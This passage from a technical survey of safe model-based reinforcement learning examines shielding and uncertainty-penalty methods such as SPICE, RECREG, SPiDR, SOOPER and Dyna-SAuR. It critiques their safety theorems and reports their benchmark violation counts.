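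A short look-ahead makes this hard to ensure. Suppose the car is driving at speed 1 towards a wall 0.5 units away, with maximum braking of 1 and no noise. With full braking it travels 0.40 units in the next five steps, so a five-step shield finds a safe plan. But the car needs 0.55 units to stop. After three steps of full braking it is 0.23 units from the wall, and braking for five more steps would take it 0.25 units further. The shield then has no safe plan, even though its model is perfect.

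When this happens, SPICE switches to a simple backup controller that has no safety guarantee. REVEL avoids this problem by using a verified backup policy, but it needs hand-written worst-case dynamics.

Even if a plan always exists, the guarantee weakens as the run gets longer. With $\delta_M = 0.0102$, the lower bound on the probability of staying safe falls from 95 per cent over five steps to 13 per cent over 200 steps.

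### What the shield costs in reward

Theorem 2 bounds the reward lost while SPICE learns. Let $R$ be the expected discounted reward, $\pi_i$ the shielded policy in round $i$ and $\pi^*$ the best safe policy. Over $T$ rounds,

$$R(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R(\pi_i)\Big] = O\Big(\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T}+\epsilon} + b + L_R\,\zeta + d + \varepsilon_\pi\Big).$$

The first three terms match REVEL's regret bound. One comes from gradient noise $\sigma$ and projection error $\epsilon$, one from sampling bias $b$, and one from the probability $\zeta$ that the shield changes an action. The two new terms come from using a learned model. The KL divergence between the model and the world is at most $d$, and the total variation distance between the current policy and the one that collected the data is at most $\varepsilon_\pi$. Neither term shrinks as the number of rounds $T$ grows,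 so more rounds help only if the model improves and the data come from a policy close to the current one.

The term $d$ is too small, because the lemma that produces it holds for total variation distance and not for KL divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, the correct term is of order $\sqrt{d}$. A divergence of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, for example, allows a total variation distance of 0.001, which is 500 times as large. The theorem also relies on Verma and colleagues' result for PROPEL, which unrealistically assumes convexity.

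### SPICE on ten control problems

Anderson and colleagues compared SPICE with two other methods on the ten benchmarks previously used for REVEL. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) learns without a world model and limits expected cost. CSC-MBPO uses the same code as SPICE, but its shield uses a neural network trained on past violations to predict whether an action is dangerous. SPICE looked five steps ahead. The table gives the number of safety violations during training.

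| Benchmark | SPICE | CSC-MBPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 6 | 2,389 | 2,374 |
| Obstacle | 2 | 124 | 708 |
| Pendulum | 1,211 | 2,610 | 1,933 |
| Road, 2D | 41 | 64 | 103 |
| Noisy road, 2D | 31 | 37 | 286 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle 2 | 1,861 | 1,773 | 5,592 |
| Car racing | 1,169 | 1,047 | 2,047 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 286 | 137 | 684 |

SPICE had fewer violations than CPO on eight benchmarks, and on two others neither had any. The paper reports average reductions (geometric means) of 89 per cent relative to CPO and 73 per cent relative to CSC-MBPO. Two benchmarks, mountain car and obstacle, account for most of the reduction relative to CSC-MBPO. On the other six where violations occurred, the average reduction is about 8 per cent. In most cases SPICE earned nearly as much reward as CPO and about as much as CSC-MBPO.

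SPICE did worse than CSC-MBPO on adaptive cruise control, car racing and obstacle 2. Anderson and colleagues suggest this is because SPICE's linear approximation may be inaccurate and because CSC-MBPO's neural network, which predicts long-term danger, can recognise a hazard more than five steps away.

On the obstacle benchmark, violations fell steadily as the look-ahead grew, but on adaptive cruise control, mountain car and the noisy 2D road, a very long look-ahead led to more violations. The allowance for error grows with every predicted step until no plan satisfies the constraints, and the backup controller has to take over.

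For example, suppose the car must also stay above a speed of 0.7, and the shield allows for an error of 0.02 per step in either direction. After eight steps, the speed could lie anywhere in a range 0.32 wide, but the permitted range is only 0.30 wide. A shield that plans eight steps ahead therefore finds no safe plan from any speed. In reality, the driver can easily stay within the limits by correcting the speed after each step. SPICE's calculation leaves out these corrections because it has to choose a fixed sequence of actions in advance.

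### Sampling imagined runs

SPICE needs a model that a linear function can approximate for several steps, which is difficult when the machine observes its surroundings through images. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) therefore introduces AMBS, a method that estimates the danger by simulation. AMBS uses DreamerV3, a neural world model that compresses images into a latent state and predicts how that state will change.

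For each proposed action, AMBS simulates 512 runs that begin with the action and then follow the task policy, which is trained to maximise reward. The runs last 15 steps, and learned estimates of later cost extend the look-ahead to 30 steps. In the experiments, the shield accepted an action only if at least 99 per cent of the runs were safe. Otherwise, a backup policy chose the action. AMBS trains this policy in the same world model to minimise violations.

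Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, had proved a guarantee for an earlier version of this shield, but only if it sampled from the true dynamics. The theorem for AMBS allows a learned model. If the model error is at most $\epsilon/n$ in every state, it says that

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

simulated runs are enough to estimate the probability of staying safe for $n$ steps to within $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

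The proof mistakenly assigns half of $\epsilon$ to the model error by comparing the average distributions over states. That comparison limits the error in the expected share of unsafe steps, but not in the probability of at least one unsafe step. In the earlier missing-pit example, a one-step error of $\epsilon/n$ changes the violation probability by almost the full $\epsilon$ and leaves almost none of it for sampling error. Halving the permitted model error to $\epsilon/(2n)$ repairs the theorem. The experiments use $\epsilon = 0.09$ and $n = 30$, so the model error must then be at most 0.0015 in every state. Even so, 512 runs only limit the chance of a wrong estimate to 25 per cent per check.

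Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS on five Atari games, with one training run per game. AMBS committed fewer violations than DreamerV3 without a shield, with reductions ranging from 21 per cent in the driving game Enduro to 97 per cent in KungFuMaster. Its best scores were similar or higher. But many violations remained, from about 11,000 in KungFuMaster to 132,000 in Enduro. In Enduro, two algorithms without a world model or a shield had fewer violations than AMBS.

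Even with accurate estimates, AMBS would not have guaranteed a safe run, because it checks each decision separately. Its target allowed a violation probability of up to 10 per cent over the next 30 steps. An agent that took this risk ten times in a row would have a 65 per cent chance of a violation within 300 steps.

### A risk budget for the whole run

RECREG, a 2026 method by Goodall and Belardinelli, limits the risk over a whole run. It also covers rules that depend on the past, such as "after picking up a diver, the submarine must surface within 30 steps". An automaton, here essentially a counter, keeps track of the rule. If we add the automaton's state to the machine's state, breaking such a rule also means entering an unsafe state.

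RECREG evaluates an action by $r(s,a)$, the probability of ever having a violation if the machine takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the backup policy. At step $t$, the shield accepts the task policy's action if $r(s_t,a_t) < \epsilon_t$, and otherwise the backup policy acts. AMBS might reject a fast approach to a bend because the task policy would not brake in time, but RECREG can accept it if the backup policy would brake in time.

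The thresholds $\epsilon_t$ form a risk budget and must add up to at most $\epsilon$, the violation probability allowed for the whole run. For a run of 100 steps and $\epsilon = 0.05$, an equal division gives 0.0005 per step. For runs without a time limit, the thresholds can shrink as

$$\epsilon_t = \frac{6\epsilon}{\pi^2 (t+1)^2},$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14159…. This allows 0.03 at the first step but only 0.000003 at the hundredth.

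Theorem 1 of RECREG states that the violation probability is at most $\epsilon$ if the backup policy's own risk from the starting state, $r(s_0)$, is below $\epsilon$. The proof leaves out part of that risk. While the backup policy acts, its future risk stays the same on average, counting a violation as a risk of 1. When the shield accepts another action, the expected risk rises by at most $\epsilon_t$. Adding up these increases gives

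$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \le r(s_0) + \sum_t \epsilon_t ,$$

which can be almost $2\epsilon$.

For example, suppose every action in the starting state has a 4 per cent risk, and the task policy then takes a risk of just under 0.0005 at each of the other 99 steps. The backup policy could avoid all the later risks. The theorem's conditions hold for $\epsilon = 0.05$, but the violation probability is 8.6 per cent. The guarantee is restored if the thresholds add up to at most $\epsilon - r(s_0)$, which is 0.01 here.

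With this correction, the guarantee holds for any task policy, even a badly trained one. Unlike SPICE, RECREG does not need a safe action to be available at every step. If every action is dangerous, the backup policy acts, and $r$ includes the risk that the backup policy will fail.

### How accurate the model must be

RECREG has three versions. The exact version uses the true transition probabilities, the model-based version estimates them by counting, and the model-free version learns the risk directly from experience.

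All three assume that if an action's risk over an unlimited time reaches the threshold, its risk within some fixed number of steps $H^*$ does too. This is plausible for a car that can no longer stop before a wall, but it fails if the backup policy carries a small risk at every step. A risk of 0.01 per cent per step adds up to 0.04 per cent over four steps and 3.9 per cent over 400. In one experiment, Goodall and Belardinelli used a look-ahead of four steps for runs of up to 400 steps.

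For the model-based version, Proposition 3 requires a model error of at most $\epsilon'/H^*$ at every state and action, where $\epsilon'$ is smaller than $\epsilon_t$. By the coupling argument, the estimated risk over $H^*$ steps is then wrong by at most $\epsilon'$, so the shield accepts an action only if its estimated risk is at most $\epsilon_t - \epsilon'$. This argument is correct if the shield calculates the modelled risk exactly. If the shield samples runs instead, the proof contains the same mistake as the one for AMBS, and correcting it again requires halving the permitted model error.

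Theorem 2 of RECREG gives the number of visits to each state and action that ensures this accuracy, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$O\left(\Big(\frac{H^*}{\epsilon'}\Big)^2 |S| \,\ln\frac{|S|\,|A|}{\delta}\right).$$

The largest environment in the experiments, a small version of Pacman, has 8,124 states and five actions. With the paper's settings of $H^* = 20$ and $\epsilon' = 0.0005$, the model error must be at most 0.000025. By the inequality from the previous section, this takes about 4.5 trillion visits to each state-action pair for $\delta = 0.0001$. If each action has only eight possible outcomes and we know which they are, 20 billion visits per pair are enough.

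The theorem's guarantee holds only after every state and action, including the dangerous ones, has been visited enough times. A working shield prevents many visits to the dangerous ones, so it keeps the model from reaching the required accuracy there. Engineers could supply the missing transition probabilities from prior knowledge, as the exact version does for all states and actions.

Estimating the risk by sampling can also take a lot of computation. With $\epsilon' = 0.0005$ and a failure chance of 0.0001, the paper's formula requires 79 million simulated runs per decision, whereas the experiments used 8,124. Calculating the risk exactly is more practical in small environments, and in the Pacman game it was about nine times as fast as simulating 10,000 runs.

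### Results in small environments

Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG on nine tasks, with ten training runs each. They measured safety as the share of the last 100 episodes that had no violation. The table covers the four tasks with reported results for all three versions.

| Task | Required safety | Exact | Model-based | Model-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | 0.985 | 0.961 |
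| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Coloured grid with a timed rule | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.979 |
| Small Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.894 |

(For the coloured grid, the paper gives the requirement as 0.99 in its results but 0.975 in its description of the task.)

In the media-streaming task, the agent must keep a data buffer from running empty for 40 steps and is penalized whenever it fills the buffer quickly. The measured safety was 0.951, which is surprising because the exact version has no model error. The standard error was 0.009, so the shortfall could be due to chance.

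It could also come from how the experiments divided the risk. An equal division is very cautious, so Goodall and Belardinelli start with the whole risk budget and subtract only each action's immediate risk. The total risk can then exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 4 per cent, and an action leads half the time to a state where the backup policy has a risk just under 8 per cent, and otherwise to a safe state. The shield accepts the action because its total risk is just under 4 per cent, and subtracts nothing because the action has no immediate risk. In the safe state, the task policy can still use the full 4 per cent, which brings the total risk to almost 6 per cent.

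ProbShield, an earlier method that also uses known transition probabilities, avoids this problem by dividing the budget among the possible next states. It had a safety of 0.990 in media streaming but incurred about a fifth more in penalties. RECREG's exact version received more reward on all four tasks.

The Pacman results depended heavily on knowing the transition probabilities. The exact version collected the food in nearly every episode and almost always avoided the ghost. The model-free version earned an average reward of 0.91 out of 1, but it had a violation in 10.6 per cent of episodes, against a limit of 1 per cent. The model-based version reduced this to 1.6 per cent, still above the limit, and earned an average reward of only 0.06.

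### RECREG with a neural world model

For games and robots that observe images, Goodall and Belardinelli combine RECREG with DreamerV3. As in AMBS, the shield simulates 512 runs for each proposed action, but the runs follow the backup policy after the first step. The shield accepts the action if at most 1 per cent of the runs contain a violation.

The guarantee claimed for this version holds only "under correct model calibration", meaning that the model's predicted risks match the real ones. If the model gives an action a 1 per cent risk, a violation must follow in 1 per cent of real cases. The shield has no other source of information, so if the model never predicts an enemy submarine that is about to appear, all 512 simulated runs can be safe and the shield will then accept a fatal action.

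A low average model error is not enough, because the task policy may favour actions whose risk the model underestimates. With the paper's settings of $\epsilon' = 0.01$ and $H^* = 30$, Proposition 3 would require a model error of at most 0.00033 at every state and action. Engineers cannot establish this by counting transitions, because the same image and latent state rarely occur twice.

Even a perfectly calibrated model would not give a useful bound with the settings in the experiments. The threshold is 0.01 at every step, and an episode of the submarine game Seaquest can last 27,000 steps, so the thresholds can add up to 270. In the robot simulations, which last 1,000 steps, they add up to 10. A probability can't exceed 1, so neither total limits it.

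The shield still reduced violations. In Seaquest, it lowered the violation rate for the rule about surfacing within 30 steps by 86 per cent compared with DreamerV3 alone. It lowered the rate for a second rule, which already matched good play, by 16 per cent. AMBS reduced violations slightly more, by 89 and 21 per cent, but scored lower. In the simplest robot task, RECREG cut the violation rate from 5.6 to 0.5 per cent, while the average reward fell from 22.2 to 17.3. Across the three robot tasks, Goodall and Belardinelli found the two shields almost indistinguishable.

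## Training policies with penalties for model uncertainty

A shield corrects a policy while the machine is running. Other methods work during training and penalise every simulated step at which the world model might be wrong. This steers the optimiser towards behaviour that the model can predict.

### The uncertainty-penalty inequality

Let $u(s,a)$ be an upper bound on the model's one-step error in total variation at state $s$ and action $a$. Unlike the single number $\varepsilon_m$, it can be small in familiar states and large elsewhere. Let $C(\pi,P)$ be the expected cost of policy $\pi$ over $H$ steps in the real environment, and $C(\pi,\hat P)$ its expected cost in the model.

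To compare them, imagine a run whose first $t$ transitions come from the model and whose remaining transitions come from the world. With $t=0$ the run is real, and with $t=H$ it is entirely modelled. Raising $t$ by one replaces a single real transition with a modelled one. If $V_{t+1}(s')$ is the real expected cost from step $t+1$ onwards, adding up these replacements gives the earlier exact formula for violations, with costs in place of risks:

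$$C(\pi,P) - C(\pi,\hat P) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s_t,a_t)-\hat P(s'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)V_{t+1}(s')\Big].$$

The inner sum is at most the total variation distance times the range of $V_{t+1}$. If $K$ is the largest such range, then

$$C(\pi,P) \;\le\; C(\pi,\hat P) + K \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\big[u(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

For costs between 0 and 1 per step, $K$ is at most $H$. With discounting, $K$ is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and the penalties are discounted like the costs. For the violation probability, the coupling argument gives $K = 1$.

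Suppose a car drives for 100 steps and is allowed at most 0.5 unsafe steps on average. One policy averages 0.2 unsafe steps in the model and stays where $u = 0.00001$, so its penalty is $100 \times 100 \times 0.00001 = 0.1$ and it averages at most 0.3 unsafe steps in reality. Another policy averages only 0.1 in the model but spends five steps where $u = 0.01$. Those steps add a penalty of 5, so training rejects this policy, although it would have ranked as safer without the penalty. If the constraint were on the probability of a violation, the same five steps would add only 0.05.

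The right-hand side can be estimated entirely by simulation and contains no coverage ratio, even where that ratio would be infinite. However, $u$ must be valid in every state the modelled runs reach, including states missing from the data. Setting $u = 1$ in those missing states is always valid, but it discourages the policy from visiting them. A valid $u$ below 1 is more useful, but finding one requires a method that can estimate how large its own prediction errors might be.

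### Gaussian processes and neural ensembles

A Gaussian process is a regression method that returns a prediction $\mu(s,a)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s,a)$, which is small near the data and grows away from them. Suppose the true next-state function $f$ belongs to a known class of smooth functions and its complexity, measured by a norm, is at most $B$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every component of $f$ then satisfies

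$$|f_j(s,a) - \mu_{n,j}(s,a)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_{n,j}(s,a), \qquad \beta_n = B + \sqrt{2\big(g_n + 1 + \ln(d_x/\delta)\big)},$$

for all states, actions and episodes $n$. Here $d_x$ is the number of state variables and $g_n$ limits how much information the data so far can contain about $f$. A model whose intervals contain the truth in this way is called calibrated. With $B = 1$, $g_n = 10$, one state variable and $\delta = 0.01$, the interval extends 6.6 standard deviations to each side.

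If the machine has Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_w$, the total variation error is at most $0.4\,\beta_n\|\sigma_n\|/\sigma_w$, and this bound can serve as $u$. For a car with $\sigma_w = 0.005$ and $\beta_n = 6.6$, keeping $u$ to 0.0001 requires a standard deviation of about 0.0000002 in the predicted speed.

Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues used such intervals in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) to find states from which a controller is sure to return to a stable point, and explored only those states. Wendl, As and colleagues point out in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) that this method divides the state space into a grid and resets the system at every step. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018), Koller and colleagues instead carried the intervals forward over several steps and kept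 a backup plan ready. These methods are hard to scale to machines with many state variables.

Larger systems usually use an ensemble, a set of neural networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. $u$ is large where the networks' predictions differ, but the predictions can be similar and all be wrong. This can happen with the car whose engine responds more strongly at speeds above those in its logs. If every network in the ensemble has the form $v' = v + \hat b a$, they all learn $\hat b \approx 0.1$, and their predictions at speed 0.9 are almost identical but badly wrong. The predictions of more flexible networks would probably differ more at 0.9, but not necessarily by enough.

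The predictions of a small ensemble often all fall on one side of the true value, even in the ideal case where theEnsemble members and the true value are independent draws from the same distribution. With five members, the true value is the largest or smallest of the six draws one time in three, and so lies outside the range of the predictions. Reducing this to 2 per cent at a single state and action takes 99 members, and calibration requires the intervals to hold at all states and actions simultaneously.

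### Penalties in offline learning

Offline methods learn from a fixed dataset, so they cannot correct an optimistic model by trying out the policy. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) introduced MOPO, which subtracts a penalty $\lambda u(s,a)$ from the reward at each imagined step. Their theorem assumes that $u$ bounds the model error, but the implementation uses the largest standard deviation predicted by any network in an ensemble, which is not guaranteed to bound it. In MOReL, the HALT state that the policy enters on leaving the trusted region acts as the most severe penalty of this kind.

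Uehara and Sun (2021) studied a version without an explicit penalty. Their method considers every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one and picks the policy with the highest worst-case return across these models. The guarantee bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of any policy that the data cover, and the bound depends on that policy's coverage ratio. If every good policy passes through unfamiliar states, the method is too pessimistic to choose any of them.

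*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma et al., 2021) applies the uncertainty penalty to costs. If the penalty's weight $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy that stays within the cost budget in the model also does so in the real environment. Such a weight is often too cautious, so the algorithm adjusts it during training, raising it when measured real costs exceed the budget and lowering it when they fall below. This makes the method practical, but the policy can exceed the budget in the real environment during training.

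### SPiDR: transferring a policy from simulators

Robot learning often uses domain randomisation, which trains a policy in many simulators with randomly chosen masses, motor strengths and other properties. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) gives an example in which this fails no matter how the properties are chosen. In one version, the action with the higher reward leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.6 in every simulator and 0.7 in the real world. For a safer action, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. If the limit on this probability is 0.6, training chooses the higher-reward action and the real robot exceeds the limit. Averaging over simulators does not help because they all have the same error.

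SPiDR penalises steps at which the simulators disagree. Its theory measures model error by the Wasserstein distance $D_W$ and assumes that the expected future cost is Lipschitz in the state, with constant $L_C$. The range $K$ in the inequality is then replaced by this constant:

$$C(\pi,P) \le \mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[C(\pi,\hat P_\xi) + \gamma L_C\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P_\xi}\big[D_W(\hat P_\xi,P)(s_t,a_t)\big]\Big],$$

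where $\xi$ denotes the randomly drawn properties. The paper's Theorem 4.2 says that a policy within budget after the penalty is also within budget in the world. It therefore concerns expected discounted cost and not violation probability. The penalty in the paper has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which the lemma does not require. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this makes it 100 times as large as necessary, but the theorem still holds.

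The real distance $D_W$ is unknown, so SPiDR samples a next state from each of $n$ simulators and uses their variance, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, instead. As and colleagues prove that the variance can bound the distance if the real dynamics are close to the average simulator, but the proof adds terms for the limited number of samples. These terms grow with the number of states, and the robots in the experiments have continuous states. For 1,000 states and eight simulators, one of the terms is already about 32 times the diameter of the state space, which is the largest possible distance between two states.

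The variance also depends only on the simulators. In the example with the tempting action, the variance is about 0.24 for that action and 0.25 for the other, whatever the real probabilities are. Only the choice of $\lambda$ can account for an error that all the simulators share.

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. They trained each policy entirely in simulation, then ran it five times on the car or ten times on the robot. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both machines, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it. SPiDR's policies also completed every trial on the robot. Policies trained with RAMU, an earlier robust method that uses a single simulator, followed the commands in 12 per cent of trials and fell in the others.

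Simpler remedies did not make domain randomisation safe for the car. Widening the range of throttle strengths from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 failed in simulated tests. Setting the cost budget to zero during training failed on the real car, partly because the optimiser could not satisfy such a strict limit.

The four-legged robot incurred a cost of 1 whenever a joint entered the outer quarter of its permitted range, and 0 otherwise. Expected future cost jumps at that boundary, so no finite $L_C$ exists and the theorem does not apply to this test. The weight $\lambda$ also came partly from real trials. The recommended procedure starts with a large value and lowers it on the robot until the measured cost approaches the budget. The first trial is safe only if the initial value is large enough, and choosing such a value requires prior knowledge of how accurate the simulators are.

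In six simulated tasks, the average penalty exceeded the difference between the costs in training and testing, though only barely for a walking humanoid. This supports the chosen weights for those policies, but the average can be large enough even if the penalty is too small in some states.

### SOOPER: falling back on a cautious policy

SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, keeps learning on the real machine. It starts with a cautious policy $\hat\pi$, trained on old data or in a simulator, that satisfies the cost constraint under every model considered plausible at the outset. The learning policy may act as long as

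$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c_\tau + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t,a_t) < d .$$

The first term is the cost incurred so far. $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the modelled cost of taking the proposed action and then following $\hat\pi$, including a penalty $\lambda\|\sigma_n\|$ at every step. If the total reaches the budget $d$, the cautious policy takes over.

The learner trains in the world model, where a simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy $\hat\pi$ would take over. The learner then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward $\hat\pi$ would collect from that point, so it gains by avoiding the takeover only if it can collect more than that estimate. A bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain encourages the learner to collect data that will reduce the uncertainty penalty later.

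According to Theorem 1, if the noise is Gaussian, the dynamics are smooth and the model is calibrated, the expected discounted cost is within budget in every episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. However, the rule as printed lets the learning policy use the full budget again after a harmless outcome, as does the risk budget in RECREG's experiments. Suppose the budget is 1, and an action leads half the time to a state where even the cautious policy will incur a cost of 1.9, and otherwise to a harmless one. The action's expected cost is 0.95, so the rule accepts it. After the harmless outcome, the rule accepts another action with an expected cost of 0.95. Ignoring discounting, the total expected cost is $0.5 \times 1.9 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 1.425$, which is over budget even though the model is perfect.

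The correction resembles the one for RECREG's theorem. Each accepted action raises the expected cost above that of following the cautious policy $\hat\pi$ from the same state. The constraint holds if the discounted sum of these increases along every run is at most $d$ minus the expected cost of $\hat\pi$ from the start. With a learned model, each increase needs a pessimistic estimate.

The weight that the theorem requires is very large:

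$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_x})\,\beta_N}{\sigma_w},$$

where $\bar C$ is at least the largest cost per step. For $\bar C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, four state variables, $\beta_N = 6.6$ and noise of 0.01, $\lambda$ is about 196,000. A standard deviation of 0.00001 at a single step then adds about 2 to the predicted cost.

A second theorem bounds the reward lost during learning. Over $N$ episodes, the total shortfall relative to the best safe policy grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt N$ times a power of the information gain. If the information gain grows slowly enough, the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. Earlier methods with comparable safety guarantees typically explored first without regard to reward, so their theory covered only the final policy.

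In the experiments, $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the predictions from an ensemble of neural networks. Wendl and colleagues found these estimates reliable in practice and note that statistical recalibration can improve them, but the proof requires calibration at every state and action, which neither fact establishes. SOOPER stayed within budget throughout learning on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy. In five repetitions on a real race car controlled 60 times per second, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward while the measured average cost stayed within the limit.

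### Constraints on sampled models

Vignola and colleagues replace the penalty with a set of complete models drawn from a Gaussian process. If one of the $M$ draws is within a small distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere, a policy that is safe in all of them, with a margin, is safe in the world. Nobody needs to know which draw is the close one. The margin is

$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

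where $T$ is the number of steps and $C_{\max}$ the largest cost per step. It has the same form as the penalty in the inequality, with a constant $u$ of $\zeta\sqrt{d_x}/\sigma_w$ at each of $T$ steps and $K = TC_{\max}$. For one state variable, 100 steps, costs of at most 1 and noise of 0.01, a margin of 0.1 requires $\zeta = 0.0000001$.

The number of draws depends on how likely a single draw is to be that close. If this probability is at least $p$, then

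$$M \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)}$$

draws include a close one with probability at least $1-\delta$. The paper derives $p = \exp\!\big(-d_x(\tfrac12B^2+\phi(\zeta))\big)$, where $\phi$ grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. If $p$ is one in a million, 95 per cent confidence takes about 3 million draws. The Gaussian-process experiments used 30, which would be enough only if $p$ were at least 9.5 per cent. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical number can be large and report that far fewer draws suffice in practice.

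The algorithm explores by requiring each policy to encounter at least a minimum amount of model uncertainty. It stops when no safe policy can do so, because the data are then sufficient to predict the cost and reward of all remaining safe policies accurately. The paper proves that the algorithm stops after finitely many episodes and that the final policy is nearly optimal among those reachable from the initial safe policies by gradual, safe changes.

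The method kept the average cost within budget in every training episode on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. A version that applied the constraint only to the average prediction exceeded the budget on both tasks. The safety theorem limits expected cost, so average cost is the right quantity to measure.

The experiment on a real race car with 45 observed values used a neural ensemble trained on earlier drives. This improved the reward and kept costs within the limit in three repetitions, whereas using only the average cost estimate led to higher costs. The formula for $M$ does not apply to this ensemble because networks trained on the same data are not draws from the Gaussian process in the proof.

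### Dyna-SAuR: a filter that avoids uncertain regions

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dyna-SAuR, which aims to limit the probability of violations. It trains a filter, similar to a shield, to keep imagined runs away from both failures and states where an ensemble's predictions are uncertain. The set of states and actions with sufficiently certain predictions serves as the trusted region $G$.

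In each state, the filter divides the possible actions with a straight boundary and replaces any proposed action on the forbidden side with the nearest permitted action. A network outputs a vector $z$ with length between 0 and 1. The direction of $z$ determines which side is permitted, and its length determines how much the filter forbids. For a car with accelerations between −1 and 1, $z = -0.25$ permits accelerations up to 0.5, and $z = -0.75$ permits only braking at 0.5 or harder. An earlier method learned the boundary's coefficients directly, so many outputs described the same boundary and others described boundaries outside the range of possible actions. Switching the filter back to that form prevented it from learning reliably.

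The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step that is safe and certain. At the first step that is unsafe or uncertain, it receives $-1/(1-\gamma)$ and the run ends. If this happens after $T$ steps, the total discounted reward is $(1-2\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, so the filter's expected reward $Q$ determines the average of $\gamma^T$. Eisele and colleagues use this to derive a lower limit on the expected time to failure. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $Q = 99$, out of a possible 100, the limit is 527 steps. A long expected time to failure is little assurance of safety on its own, because a machine could fail at once in a tenth of its runs and last very long in the others.

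The same expected reward also yields a bound on the probability of a failure or exit. By Markov's inequality,

$$\Pr(T \le H) \;\le\; \gamma^{-H}\,\frac{1-(1-\gamma)Q}{2},$$

which is 1.4 per cent for $Q = 99$ and $H = 100$. This limits $q_H(G)$ in the combined bound, so adding $H\varepsilon_m$ would give a bound on the real violation probability. But the calculation needs the exact $Q$ for the policy that will run behind the filter, and the algorithm has only a learned estimate. It trains the filter against random actions and a noisy version of the previous policy, then trains a new policy behind it. It also stops training the filter when imagined runs no longer get longer, without comparing their failure rate with a target.

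In each of ten runs, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once while learning to move a cart with a balanced pole to the end of its track. On this task and a simulated two-legged walker, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than three other methods. Among the safety methods, its return was the highest on the cart and similar to the best on the walker.

These counts leave out the initial data, which took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker. The researchers collected this data without a safety constraint and replaced every second action with a random one. The methods used for comparison received the same number of uncounted steps. Collecting such data on a real walking robot could cause many falls, but it would be unnecessary if suitable logs already existed.

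Eisele and colleagues also tested whether the ensemble was accurate where it was certain, which transfer to the world requires. For the cart, they compared predictions with the true simulator on two grids of 6,561 states, with 32 actions in each state. For all five models tested, every prediction in the certain region was within 0.01 of the true next state, and the accurate region was considerably larger than the certain one. This is direct evidence that the uncertainty estimate is cautious, but each grid varied only two of the four state variables, and they did not run such a test for the walker. The tolerance is also too wide to certify a long run. Even if the dynamics do not amplify errors, 0.01 per step can add up to 0.42 in 42 steps, and the largest permitted angle of the pole is 0.42 radians.

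### Learning from data with few violations

An offline dataset may contain no violations, because operators stop the machine in time. If someone intervenes when a robot is about to hit an obstacle, the last recorded state counts as safe, although the robot could no longer have avoided the collision on its own. A method that learns danger only from recorded violations would treat this state like any other.

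*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents PROCO, which uses a large language model to turn a written description of the safety rule into a program that labels states as safe or unsafe. The language model is instructed to make the program stricter than the rule. If the data include a few violations (at most 100 transitions), the program should label all of them unsafe. The share of safe data it labels unsafe must also be neither too small nor too large. PROCO then simulates runs in an ensemble of learned models to find states from which a violation cannot be avoided. At each step, it assumes the most dangerous next state that any model in the ensemble predicts.

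Under the first guarantee, this procedure recognises every such state if the true next state is always among the ensemble's predictions and a violation follows within a fixed number of steps. Xue and colleagues say that the accuracy condition rarely holds in practice. A second theorem therefore allows a KL divergence of up to $\delta$ per step and subtracts an error proportional to $t\delta$ from the danger estimate, where $t$ is the number of steps until the violation. However, as with SPICE's reward bound, the argument depends on total variation distance, so Pinsker's inequality gives $t\sqrt{\delta/2}$ instead, which is 50 times $t\delta$ when $\delta = 0.0002$.

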